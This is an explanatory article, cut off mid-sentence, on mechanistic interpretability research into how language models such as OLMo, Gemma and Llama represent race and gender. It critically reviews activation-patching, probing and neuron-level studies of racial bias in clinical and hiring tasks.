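# How language models represent race, and what this means for detecting and correcting bias

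## What does it mean for race to be distributed inside a language model?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train them on huge collections of human writing, and hospitals and employers have begun to use them on records about individual people. These records often contain clues to a person's race, such as an explicit label ("a Black patient"), a name, a dialect or a first language. Models pick up these clues, which sometimes change their answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have looked for the place where a model stores this information, partly in the hope of turning off its influence. Several have concluded that there is no single place and that race is "distributed", a term that covers several different findings.

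In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 summaries of women's hospital stays that mentioned anxiety but not depression. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, whether each patient was at risk of depression. When the first line of the prompt described the patient as Black instead of white, the share of "yes" answers rose by 4.3 percentage points, although the notes were identical. The researchers then removed race from the prompt and instead copied the numbers that the model had computed for the word "Black" or "White" in another sentence into its processing of the note. In one example, the model's answer with "White" inserted was that there was no indication of risk, but with "Black" inserted it was that the patient was at risk, "given her anxiety and interest in complementary/alternative medicine".

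Not every model behaves like this. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 points more often. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases and found no significant differences in 1,386 comparisons after correcting for multiple testing, although its estimates were much less precise for opioid decisions than for pain ratings. A model that answers even-handedly may still have information about race that does not affect that particular task, which is one reason to look inside it.

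### What a paired test measures

All three studies use a paired test, in which researchers run the same case twice, change only the signal of race, and compare the outputs. The test implicitly defines racial bias as any difference between the two outputs, so a gap in favour of Black applicants is as much a bias as one in favour of White applicants. For yes-or-no answers, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and the gap is the Black version's score minus the White version's, averaged over the cases. The 4.3-point gap above is an average of 0.043. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) similarly treats fairness as the same decision for the same qualifications, whatever the applicant's race.

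In practice nobody can change only the race in a text. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, so they added other cues to their test résumés, such as affiliations and languages. They then tested whether four models could identify the intended group. The models named it in at least 98.5% of answers for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in only 8% for the White versions, where they mostly answered that they could not tell. Comparing "Black" and "White" versions of a text may therefore often mean comparing a person whose race the model recognizes with one whose race it does not.

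Models also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the model changed 14.1%. The first number alone would have looked like a sizeable gender effect. The problem is worst for flip rates, which count changes in both directions. In a signed average like the 4.3 points, random flips tend to cancel, but the specific words used to signal race can still push answers in one direction for reasons unrelated to race. Paraphrases give one baseline, and Young and Matthews add another by rerunning the unchanged prompt to measure how much the answers vary on their own.

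Racial categories are social constructions that differ between countries, and the experiments use whichever coarse version their datasets contain, as Hu, Li and Gao (2026) acknowledge in *Tracing the Latent Threads*. In one dataset, they merged the labels "asian" and "chinese" into Asian, and "latino" and "mexican" into Latino. In another, of clinical notes, they could study only White, Black and Asian patients, because the dataset held only three patients labelled Native American or Alaska Native and none labelled Pacific Islander. Russian was the most common language clue among the White patients in those notes, so a classifier they trained to recognise White patients from indirect clues associated them with Russia and Eastern Europe. Nguyen and Tan took their White, Black and Latino names from earlier research and used GPT-4 to generate the Asian ones. A "race direction" inside a model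 is whatever separates labels like these, so finding one is not evidence that race is a natural kind.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model that Nguyen and Tan studied, each vector has 2,048 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 18 of them in Gemma. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in:

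new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the set of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

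Attention heads carry information between tokens. Nguyen and Tan's admissions prompt gives an applicant's name, grades, clubs and recommendation letters, and ends with a request for "Yes" or "No". The model computes its answer from the vector at the last token, which at the start holds nothing about the applicant. Heads have to copy the relevant facts there from earlier tokens. If the name affects the decision, they must also copy some information about the name.

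MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token's vector at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP layer combines them into a representation of the landmark. The MLP layer expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function to each coordinate, and shrinks the result back. Each coordinate of the expanded vector is a neuron. A neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

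Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as "Black" or "Hispanic". The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, so that concepts become "smeared" across the network, in the words of *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains unproven for large models and that neurons can respond to several things without it.

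### Directions, subspaces and a four-neuron example

Because single neurons make poor units of analysis, researchers look for directions. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which a concept varies. A common way to find one is to average the activations for texts about each of two groups and subtract one average from the other. To measure the concept in an activation a, researchers scale the direction to a vector u of length 1, multiply a and u coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. The result, called the projection of a on u, is roughly the amount of the concept in that activation.

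Suppose an MLP layer has only four neurons, the race direction is u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and some text produces the activation (2, 2, 2, 2). The projection of this activation on u is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. If a researcher notices that the first neuron responds to race and sets it to zero, the activation becomes (0, 2, 2, 2) and the projection falls to 3, so three quarters of the signal remains. If ten thousand neurons contributed equally, zeroing the twenty most suspected of encoding race would remove only 0.2% of the signal.

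Subtracting the projection instead removes the whole signal. Four times u is (2, 2, 2, 2), and taking that away from the original activation leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), with a projection of 0. Although race was spread over every neuron, it was still a single direction, so anyone who knew u could delete it in one step.

That activation contained only race, so a second example is needed to show how each edit affects other information. The activation (5, 2, 2, −1) also has a projection of 4. Subtracting it leaves (3, 0, 0, −3). The race reading is now 0, and the difference between the first and last neurons, which might encode something useful such as the patient's age, is still 6. Zeroing the first neuron instead gives (0, 2, 2, −1), which leaves a race reading of 1.5 and shrinks that difference from 6 to 1.

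A single direction is often not enough to represent race. Several directions together span a subspace, and researchers can delete or average a concept within a subspace just as they can along a line. Just separating the averages of four racial groups may take up to three directions. Nguyen and Tan used 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of the 3,072 in LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They chose those sizes because they worked best for reducing bias, so the numbers do not measure how many dimensions race occupies. A concept also need not lie in a flat subspace. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that models store concepts as straight directions a useful approximation that fails in some documented cases.

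### Three questions about race in a model

Finding a race direction invites the conclusion that the model is biased. That conclusion skips two steps.

The first question is whether race can be read from the activations at all. Researchers answer this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label such as "Black" or "Asian" from activations alone. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. If a hospital note contains the word "Black", the vector for that word contains this information from the first layer on, even if no later computation uses it.

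To learn whether the model uses the information, someone has to change it and watch the output. There are several ways to do so:

- Activation patching replaces activations from one run of the model with activations from another.
- Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction while the model runs, so that a researcher can turn a concept up or down.
- Ablation sets a neuron, a head or a direction to zero or to some neutral value, like both edits in the four-neuron example.

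The second half of Ahsan and colleagues' depression experiment used activation patching. They ran the sentence "The patient is Black." through OLMo, saved the layer-20 residual stream at the word "Black", doubled it, and used it to replace the activation at the last token of the hospital-note prompt. They did the same with "White". To check that the insertion had worked, they prompted the model for the patient's race. The output was the inserted race in 79% of cases for Black and 76% for White, and was never the other of the two. The gap in predicted depression risk was 8.25 points, averaged over four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8.

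This is good evidence that race information at that position can change the answer, but weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention. The copied activation contains everything the model had computed at the word "Black", including whatever else it associates with the word, and doubling it may produce values that ordinary text never does. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an intervention can affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. The gap from patching was also nearly twice the 4.3-point gap from stating race in the prompt. The model may answer more guardedly when race is stated explicitly, but the doubling or the different prompts could explain the difference just as well.

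Measuring activations can't settle whether a model's use of race is a bias, because that depends on the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues argue that representing race is not a problem in itself, and that bias comes from how a model uses the representation in a task. A model has to represent race to translate a sentence about segregation, for example. If the same information changes a hiring decision between two otherwise identical applicants, that is racial bias by the paired-test definition. The depression result also counts as bias by this definition, but Ahsan and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors diagnosed depression more often in Black adults, so the model may be reproducing a pattern in medical records. Whether it should do so is a separate question about medicine and fairness. Yang and colleagues' method likewise tests whether a model is sensitive to an attribute,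 not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

### Five senses of "distributed"

Barez and colleagues trace the word "distributed" to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton, who showed that networks can learn to represent a concept across many units. The four-neuron example shows this distribution over neurons, and Hu and colleagues report it for race in three open models. Editing neurons one at a time doesn't work on a concept distributed this way, but the distribution is much less of a problem for editing directions. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as many rarely active features, are one attempt to undo it.

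How many dimensions race takes up is a separate question from whether it is spread across neurons. In the example, race was spread across all four neurons but took up only one dimension. It could also take up several dimensions, and deleting one direction would then leave the others for the model to use. Three neurons that each respond to a different group take up three dimensions, even though no group is spread across several neurons.

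Race can also be distributed over tokens. Nguyen and Tan tested where in Gemma swapping the contents of the race subspace had the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicant's name. The two swaps led to the same decision in up to 66% of cases at the last token of the name and up to 85% at the final token of the prompt. At most other positions, the swaps agreed no more often than chance. Nguyen and Tan suspect that the lower figure at the name is partly an artefact, because names of different lengths misalign the tokens. The race information was still in at least two places, and an edit at one does not automatically change the other.

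Because race information is distributed over layers, removing it at one layer may not keep it out of the model's answer. Suppose that a head in layer 5 copies race information from the name to the final token, adding 4u to the residual stream there. At layer 10, a researcher subtracts the projection onto u, and the reading at the final token drops from 4 to 0. A probe at that point would find nothing along u. But the edit doesn't change the residual stream at the name, and in layer 14 another head copies race information from there and adds 3u to the final token, so the reading is 3 when the model answers. To keep it at 0, the researcher would have to repeat the subtraction after every layer that writes race information, or remove the information at the name before any head can copy it.

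In that case the later head would have written the same 3u with or without the edit. Networks can also compensate actively. When someone disables an earlier component, later layers do more, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues list this as one reason why finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Ahsan and colleagues found signs that race is distributed over layers in OLMo. Patching race had an effect in both early and middle layers, while gender was located mainly in the middle ones.

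Finally, race can be distributed over contexts, meaning that the model encodes it differently from task to task. Even if each encoding is a single direction at a single layer, a researcher who found the one used in one setting would miss the one used in the next. Nguyen and Tan saw a version of this in Gemma. The subspace that had reduced its bias when their admissions prompt was a paragraph no longer worked when they rewrote the prompt as a bulleted list. Of the five senses, this one is the most difficult for anyone who wants to correct a model once and then deploy it widely, because even careful testing in the original setting would not reveal the problem.

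## Is race harder to locate than gender?

The depression experiment on OLMo was part of a larger study in which Ahsan and colleagues used the same method to search for gender and race inside models and compared the results. They concluded that gender is "highly localized" and race "somewhat more distributed". The first version of their paper covered only OLMo-7B-Instruct and listed that as a limitation. The published paper adds the instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and OLMo-2-32B, a larger successor to the first model.

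### Patients invented by a model

The researchers needed a task in which the model supplies the patient's race and gender itself, so they took one from *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024). In that study, GPT-4 wrote vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients, for each of 18 diagnoses. Ten prompts run 100 times each gave 1,000 vignettes per diagnosis. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black and 835 were female. For multiple sclerosis, 928 of the 970 patients with a stated gender were female. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black people and in women, and multiple sclerosis is more common in women, but GPT-4 exaggerated these differences. Telling it to avoid bias did not fix this, because it then over-represented women and Black patients for every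 disease.

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, adapted the same prompts to 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of them, by an average of 30 points. The newer GPT-4o did so in 11, by an average of 19 points, and over-represented women in the other four. According to Young and Matthews, there have been many recent clinical audits and most found that models are biased, although the audits measure different things.

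Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4's activations, so Ahsan and colleagues turned to open models, and first confirmed that OLMo-7B had similar biases. Women made up 98% of the sarcoidosis patients it generated and 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 64% and 76% in US studies. It made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black (37.6% in reality) and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian (21.1% in reality). Ahsan and colleagues also state that 97% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were women, but Zack and colleagues reported that figure for rheumatoid arthritis, and 84% for sarcoidosis. This error doesn't affect the experiments, which are based on OLMo's own numbers.

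### How the patching works

The researchers used activation patching to change a multiple sclerosis patient's gender from female to male, much as in the depression experiment, but they patched MLP activations. They saved the activation at "Male" in "The patient is Male", inserted it at the same layer in place of one token's activation in the vignette prompt, and checked how likely the model then was to write "Male" as the patient's gender.

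They chose MLP layers because earlier work had found that these layers enrich a word's vector with facts about the thing it names. This choice limits what a patch can do, because replacing one layer's contribution leaves in place what the other layers have added.

To compare patches, they used the rewrite score, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had used to grade edits to a model's factual knowledge. If p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it, then

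rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

A patch that raises the probability of "Male" from 0.10 to 0.55 gains 0.45 out of a possible 0.90, so it scores 0.5. A patch that raises it from 0.60 to 0.80 also scores 0.5, because it gains 0.20 out of a possible 0.40. A score of 0 means no change, and a negative score means "Male" became less likely.

Ahsan and colleagues computed this score for each combination of token and layer in OLMo-7B, averaged over six conditions for which the model over-represents women. The effect was clearest at layer 18, on the last token of the condition's name (for "multiple sclerosis", the end of "sclerosis"). They then patched only that token at that layer and generated 1,000 complete vignettes per condition. Copying the activation unchanged did not flip the gender, but multiplying it by 2 or more made every patient male.

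The rest of the vignette stayed much the same. In their example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42, became Mr. John Smith, aged 45, and both had multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The text also stayed fluent after the patch. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, remained between about 3 and 4, compared with 15.5 for a vignette the researchers deliberately garbled.

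The next table gives the share of male patients in the other three models. OLMo-2-32B has only one row because it did not over-represent women for sarcoidosis.

| Model | Layer | Condition | Before | One layer patched | One layer, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Multiple sclerosis | 0.07 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Sarcoidosis | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | Multiple sclerosis | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
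| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | Sarcoidosis | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 39 | Multiple sclerosis | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In every model, changing one layer was enough to change most patients' gender. OLMo-7B and Llama needed scaling, but Gemma did not, and scaling by as much as 20 added almost nothing. Gemma also had high gender scores at layers 10 and 16, and at layer 24 for sarcoidosis. So "localised" here means that a change at one layer is enough, though several layers may hold the information.

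The strongest evidence that gender can be located comes from patching in activations from words that don't refer to gender. The researchers took the activation at "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer, which only occurs in male bodies, and inserted it into prompts about sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis. When they scaled the activation, every patient again became male. An activation from preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%, and to 100% when doubled. Outside medicine, the "prostate" patch changed "she" to a male pronoun in 25 of 26 test sentences such as "The nurse was fired because she...", and a larger scaling factor changed the last one. OLMo-7B therefore seems to use the same representation of maleness for words, diseases and occupations. The paper doesn't report a similar test for race, such as whether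 an activation from "sarcoidosis" makes other patients Black.

### Patching race

For race, the researchers tried to change OLMo-7B's hepatitis B patients from Asian to Black, white or Hispanic, and its sarcoidosis patients from Black to Asian, white or Hispanic. Patching had an effect in two regions of the model, an early one at layer 4 and a middle one at layers 18 to 20. Patching a single layer changed race less reliably than it changed gender, even with scaling.

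They then tried sliding-window patching, which replaces the activations of several neighbouring layers at once. This raised the share of patients with the intended race, which they took as a sign that race information "is more dispersed". The other models gave the following results, averaged over three target races. Llama's racial distribution was not skewed for sarcoidosis, and Gemma's was not skewed for hepatitis B, so each was tested on one condition.

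| Model | Condition | One layer patched | One layer, scaled up | Sliding window | Layers in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hepatitis B | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sarcoidosis | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Hepatitis B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Sarcoidosis | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 11 |

The cleanest comparison is in Gemma, because the gender and race results are for the same disease, sarcoidosis. Patching one layer made 92% of patients male but gave only 24% the intended race. OLMo-2-32B has a similar gap, but its two results are for different diseases.

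Llama fits the pattern less well. Without scaling, intervening on a single layer worked almost as badly for gender (0.23 and 0.19) as for race (0.16). With scaling, the scores rose to 1.00 for gender and 0.66 for race. Race was still harder to change, but intervening on one layer produced the intended race for two thirds of patients, so that layer clearly carries some information about race. Ahsan and colleagues also describe the single-layer effect in Llama as pronounced.

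### What the window adds

The last column of the table is easy to misread because of how the paper defines its window sizes. Hase and colleagues use "a window of three" to mean three layers, but Ahsan and colleagues count the neighbours on each side, so their window of 1 covers three layers and their window of 5 covers eleven. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so the largest window replaces the MLP activations in about a third of the model. An intervention that large could well succeed where a single-layer one fails, regardless of how the model stores race.

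*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) measured how much patching a window of neighbouring MLP layers together can exaggerate their effect. It tested GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, and compared each joint patch with the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. The two results should roughly agree if the layers act independently, but the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40 times as large for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

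They suggest two reasons. The layers may together carry out a step that none of them can do alone, which would be a real form of distribution. Or the joint patch may block the original information from flowing through the window, whereas after a single-layer patch the other layers can restore it. The second reason could easily apply to the vignettes. The patch is applied to the disease name, where MLP layers presumably supply much of what the model associates with sarcoidosis, including that its patients are often Black. Replacing eleven layers there inserts a new race and also deletes much of the old association, so a high score could come from either effect or both.

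Ahsan and colleagues' detailed results for OLMo-7B, which are in an appendix, are less clear-cut than their summary. The shares below are averages over the three target races. The scaled column uses the better of the two factors tested, 2 and 5. The largest window around layer 4 has only ten layers because it is cut off at the model's first layer.

| Condition and central layer | One layer | One layer, scaled up | 3 layers | 7 layers | 10 or 11 layers |
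|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B, layer 4 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Sarcoidosis, layer 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Hepatitis B, layer 19 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Sarcoidosis, layer 19 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

At layer 4, patching one layer works as well as patching ten, but patching three works much worse. If race were spread over neighbouring layers, patching more of them should help, or at least do no harm. It is unclear why patching three layers hurts, but the early results do not support the idea that a wider patch captures more of the race information.

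At layer 19, the window does help on average, mostly because of the Hispanic target. Patching a single layer changed at most 12% of patients to Hispanic for hepatitis B and 17% for sarcoidosis, while the largest window changed 97% and 91%. For the other two targets, a single layer scaled by 5 matched or beat the window, averaging about 0.52 against 0.35 for hepatitis B and 0.76 against 0.74 for sarcoidosis. The window still beats an unscaled single layer for these targets, so part of its advantage may come from being a stronger intervention, as scaling is.

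The better evidence that race is distributed in OLMo-7B is that patches work at two separate depths. But these may be two stages of one process rather than two independent stores, since every later layer can use what layer 4 writes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a process of this kind. In the smaller models it studied, some attention heads attend strongly to words such as "Asian" in a description of the persona the model should adopt. Replacing the activations of early MLP layers at that word with those from a run with the word "good" made these heads attend to it much less. This example uses a single question and a word that names the race outright, so it only suggests how the early and middle effects in OLMo might be connected.

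The objection about large windows is much weaker for Gemma, because its window covers just three of 42 layers and raised the share from 0.24 to 0.91. Applying the same windows to gender could have strengthened the case. Gemma's gender patches reached only 85% and 92%. If patching three layers raised those numbers to 100%, the difference between race and gender would look more like one of degree.

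### Two genders and many races

The comparison also favours gender because the study used only two genders. A patch that merely erases "female" leaves "male" as the only alternative, while one that erases "Asian" leaves several other races.

Suppose a patch sets the intended attribute in 40% of vignettes, and in the other 60% only erases the original association, so that the model picks evenly among the options. With two genders, the intended one appears in 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/2 = 70% of vignettes. With four races, the intended one appears in 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/4 = 55%. The patch works equally well in both cases but scores 15 points lower for race. Real models don't pick evenly. The number of options has too small an effect to explain Gemma's gap between 92% and 24%, but it could explain a good part of a smaller gap, such as the one in OLMo-7B at layer 4.

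Success also varied widely by target race. With the best single-layer setting at layer 4, the share of OLMo-7B's hepatitis B patients who changed to each target was 99% for Hispanic, 88% for Black and only 50% for white. Averaging the three targets hides the fact that some races were about as easy to assign as gender. One possible reason for the lower white figure is that writers often leave whiteness unstated, so the word "Caucasian" may give the model less information.

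The tests were also narrow in range. The race experiments cover two diseases and, in OLMo-7B, use a single prompt, while the gender vignettes came from ten prompts. Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their prompts much and that this can substantially affect results.

### Race and gender in clinical decisions

Race looks easier to locate in the depression test than in the vignettes. To test gender, the researchers replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." in the 1,000 hospital summaries with "patient", then inserted "Male" or "Female" at layer 18, just as they had inserted race at layer 20. The model rated patients as at risk more often with "Female" than with "Male", by 3.50 points (spread 2.2). The gap for race was 8.25 points (spread 5.8). Given those spreads, it is uncertain whether race had a larger effect. When the researchers instead stated the gender in the prompt,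 the gap was 3.6 points, close to the 4.3 for race.

The patch assigned the intended gender in 96% of cases for women and 94% for men, and the intended race in 79% and 76% for the two groups. Patching one layer, without a window of layers, was probably enough to assign race in most cases because this test patched the residual stream instead of the MLP activations. Several MLP layers may each contribute part of the race information, but by layer 20 it can all be in one place in the stream. A single edit there can change all of it, so race can look more or less distributed depending on which part of the model one patches.

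In the other clinical test, OLMo-7B ranked possible diagnoses for a patient by likelihood. The researchers inserted gender or race as before, sampled 500 lists, and checked where the correct diagnosis appeared. Its average position differed by 0.24 places between men and women (p = 0.004) and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients (p = 0.02). Both differences are statistically significant, but a shift of 0.08 places would rarely matter to a doctor. Gender was tested on only one case, a 63-year-old with a worsening cough, and race on another, a 54-year-old with heart valve disease and fever, so comparing the two differences can't show which attribute has more influence.

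### Evidence from other studies

Probes, however, detect race as well as gender when a text states it explicitly. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes on six open models for four attributes, including gender and race. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When every text contained an explicit marker of the attribute, the AUC was about 1.0 throughout.

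Ordinary text is different, because many sentences contain no marker. Hai and Li derive a formula for the best AUC that a probe can reach when only a share α of texts has one. If the markers themselves are perfectly clear, it simplifies to

best AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

The limit is 0.995 when 90% of texts contain markers and 0.755 when 30% do. English uses pronouns to mark gender in most sentences about a person, but mentions race far less often. A probe trained on ordinary text could therefore detect gender much more accurately than race, even if the model represented both in exactly the same way.

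*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared the distances between 169 demographic groups inside Mistral-7B with the distances between those groups' answers in US opinion surveys. The match was weakest for groups defined by race and religion. After correcting for the choice of the best attention head out of 1,024, their correlation was 0.21 to 0.32, compared with 0.41 to 0.52 for groups defined by race and political party and 0.59 to 0.63 for age and party. The race and religion result also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The study did not compare race with gender, and a model could represent race clearly without arranging racial groups by their political opinions.

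*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) provides more direct counter-evidence. It traced gender and nationality bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, and found that both depended on a small share of the connections between components, concentrated in a few layers. Nationality differs from race, but it also has many categories and associated stereotypes. An attribute of this kind evidently doesn't have to be spread throughout a model.

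Evidence at a finer scale is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that race was distributed across neurons, but they did not test gender. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found a single sparse-autoencoder latent that tracks references to Black patients.

### What "somewhat more distributed" can support

The phrase fairly describes the results of the experiment behind it. In Gemma and OLMo-2-32B, patching one MLP layer at the disease name changed the patient's gender in most vignettes but race in few. In OLMo-7B and Llama, patching changed race less reliably than gender, but one layer was often enough. The experiment doesn't justify the stronger claim that race has no particular location in a language model, and the residual-stream results are evidence against it.

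Even if race is harder to locate than gender, it does not follow that racial bias is harder to correct. Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact helps predict how well it can be edited, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They first measured how much each layer seemed to contribute to recalling a fact, then edited the layers' weights to change it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the measured location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts that seemed to be stored there. The study tested facts rather than race, and permanent weight edits rather than temporary patches, but its results are still a reason not to choose where to intervene based on where information appears to be.

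A fairer test would use windows of the same size for both attributes and score each race separately against gender. It would also patch the residual stream and the MLP layers in the same vignettes, to see whether race is spread over the whole model or only over the layers that write it.

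## Which neurons respond to race, and why are there so many?

Patching an MLP layer replaces the output of all its neurons at once, so it can't identify which ones carry information about race. Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each of its 32 MLP layers. The most detailed search for race neurons is *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026), earlier titled *Tracing the Latent Threads*. The researchers searched Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, models of similar size from China, France and the United States, and concluded that race is "distributed across many internal units". They found many neurons, but the number depended largely on how they searched, and changing a handful was often enough to change a model's answer.

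### From a probe to a list of neurons

Hu and colleagues first trained probes, which are linear classifiers, to predict which group a text was about from the final layer's residual stream, averaged over all the text's tokens. Each probe learns one direction per group. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated toxic statements about minorities, the probes were right for 75% to 78% of texts. On C-REACT, a collection of 17,281 sentences from real hospital notes, they were right for 90% to 94% of sentences that stated the patient's race, and for 76% to 82% of those that only hinted at it by mentioning a language or a country.

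The next step was to find neurons that write along these directions. Every neuron has a fixed output vector v, which can be compared with a group's direction w:

cosine similarity = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

Here w · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |w| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means the neuron writes exactly in the group's direction, and 0 means it writes nothing in that direction. The researchers ranked all neurons in the last four MLP layers by this score and kept the top 20.

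They then examined each candidate neuron with a technique called the logit lens. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the same matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely when it is active. The researchers kept a neuron only if its top 20 words clearly fitted the group. Most of the neurons they kept were also more active on texts about their own group than on texts about others, although the difference was smaller for the Asian and Native American neurons.

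The surviving neurons cover many different aspects of race:

| Aspect | Group | Model | Some of the words the neuron promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group label | Black | Mistral | Black, blacks, African |
| Country | Asian | Llama | Chinese, China, Beijing, Shanghai |
| Surname | Asian | Llama | Li, Huang, Wang, Chen |
| Language and nationality | Latino | Llama | Spanish, Hispanic, Mexican, Argentine |
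| Religion | Middle Eastern | Llama | Islamic, mosques, Muhammad |
| History | Black | Qwen | racist, Harlem, segregation |
| Stereotype | Black | Llama | tropical, jungle, Congo, mango |

Some of this variety comes from how the categories were defined. Hu and colleagues built the Middle Eastern group by merging ToxiGen's labels for Middle Eastern people, Muslims and Jews, which helps explain why one of its neurons promotes "Rabbi" and another "mosques".

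Several neurons are only partly about race. One of Qwen's neurons for Black patients promotes "Kenya" and the Chinese word for South Africa, but also "ctx", programmers' abbreviation for "context". A Llama neuron for Native Americans promotes "native" and "energy". Another promotes "colonial" and "colonization", which the researchers count as a harmful association, but it also promotes "Colonel" and "Colin", so it seems to be partly about spelling. The corresponding neurons in Qwen and Mistral also promote "imperial", which fits the researchers' reading better. The neurons that promote "black" also tend to promote "dark" or "blacklist", so they may represent the word rather than the group of people.

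### Stated race and indirect clues

For the hospital notes, the researchers trained separate probes on direct mentions of race, such as "AA female" for an African American woman, and on indirect ones, such as a patient's language. The directions from the direct probes mostly correspond to general labels like "Asian" and "African", while those from the indirect probes correspond to places, such as Haiti and Nigeria for Black patients. Hu and colleagues take this to confirm that models encode race through "multiple pathways".

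The lists of neurons support the idea that direct and indirect mentions of race involve different neurons for White patients, but the evidence is weaker for Black patients. In Llama, the only neuron for direct mentions of White patients promotes the word "white" in several languages, while the neurons for indirect mentions promote Russian and Central European words. For Black patients in Qwen and Mistral, every neuron on the indirect list is also on the direct list. These neurons promote words such as "African", "Kenya" and "Nigeria", so the models may well use the same neurons for the label and the places associated with it.

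### Changing a handful of neurons

To find out whether the neurons affect a model's answers, the researchers gave each model sentences with only indirect clues and asked it to classify the patient as White, Black or African American, or Asian. They then changed the neurons tied to the model's most common error. If a neuron's activation was a, they replaced it with

new activation = −k × |a|

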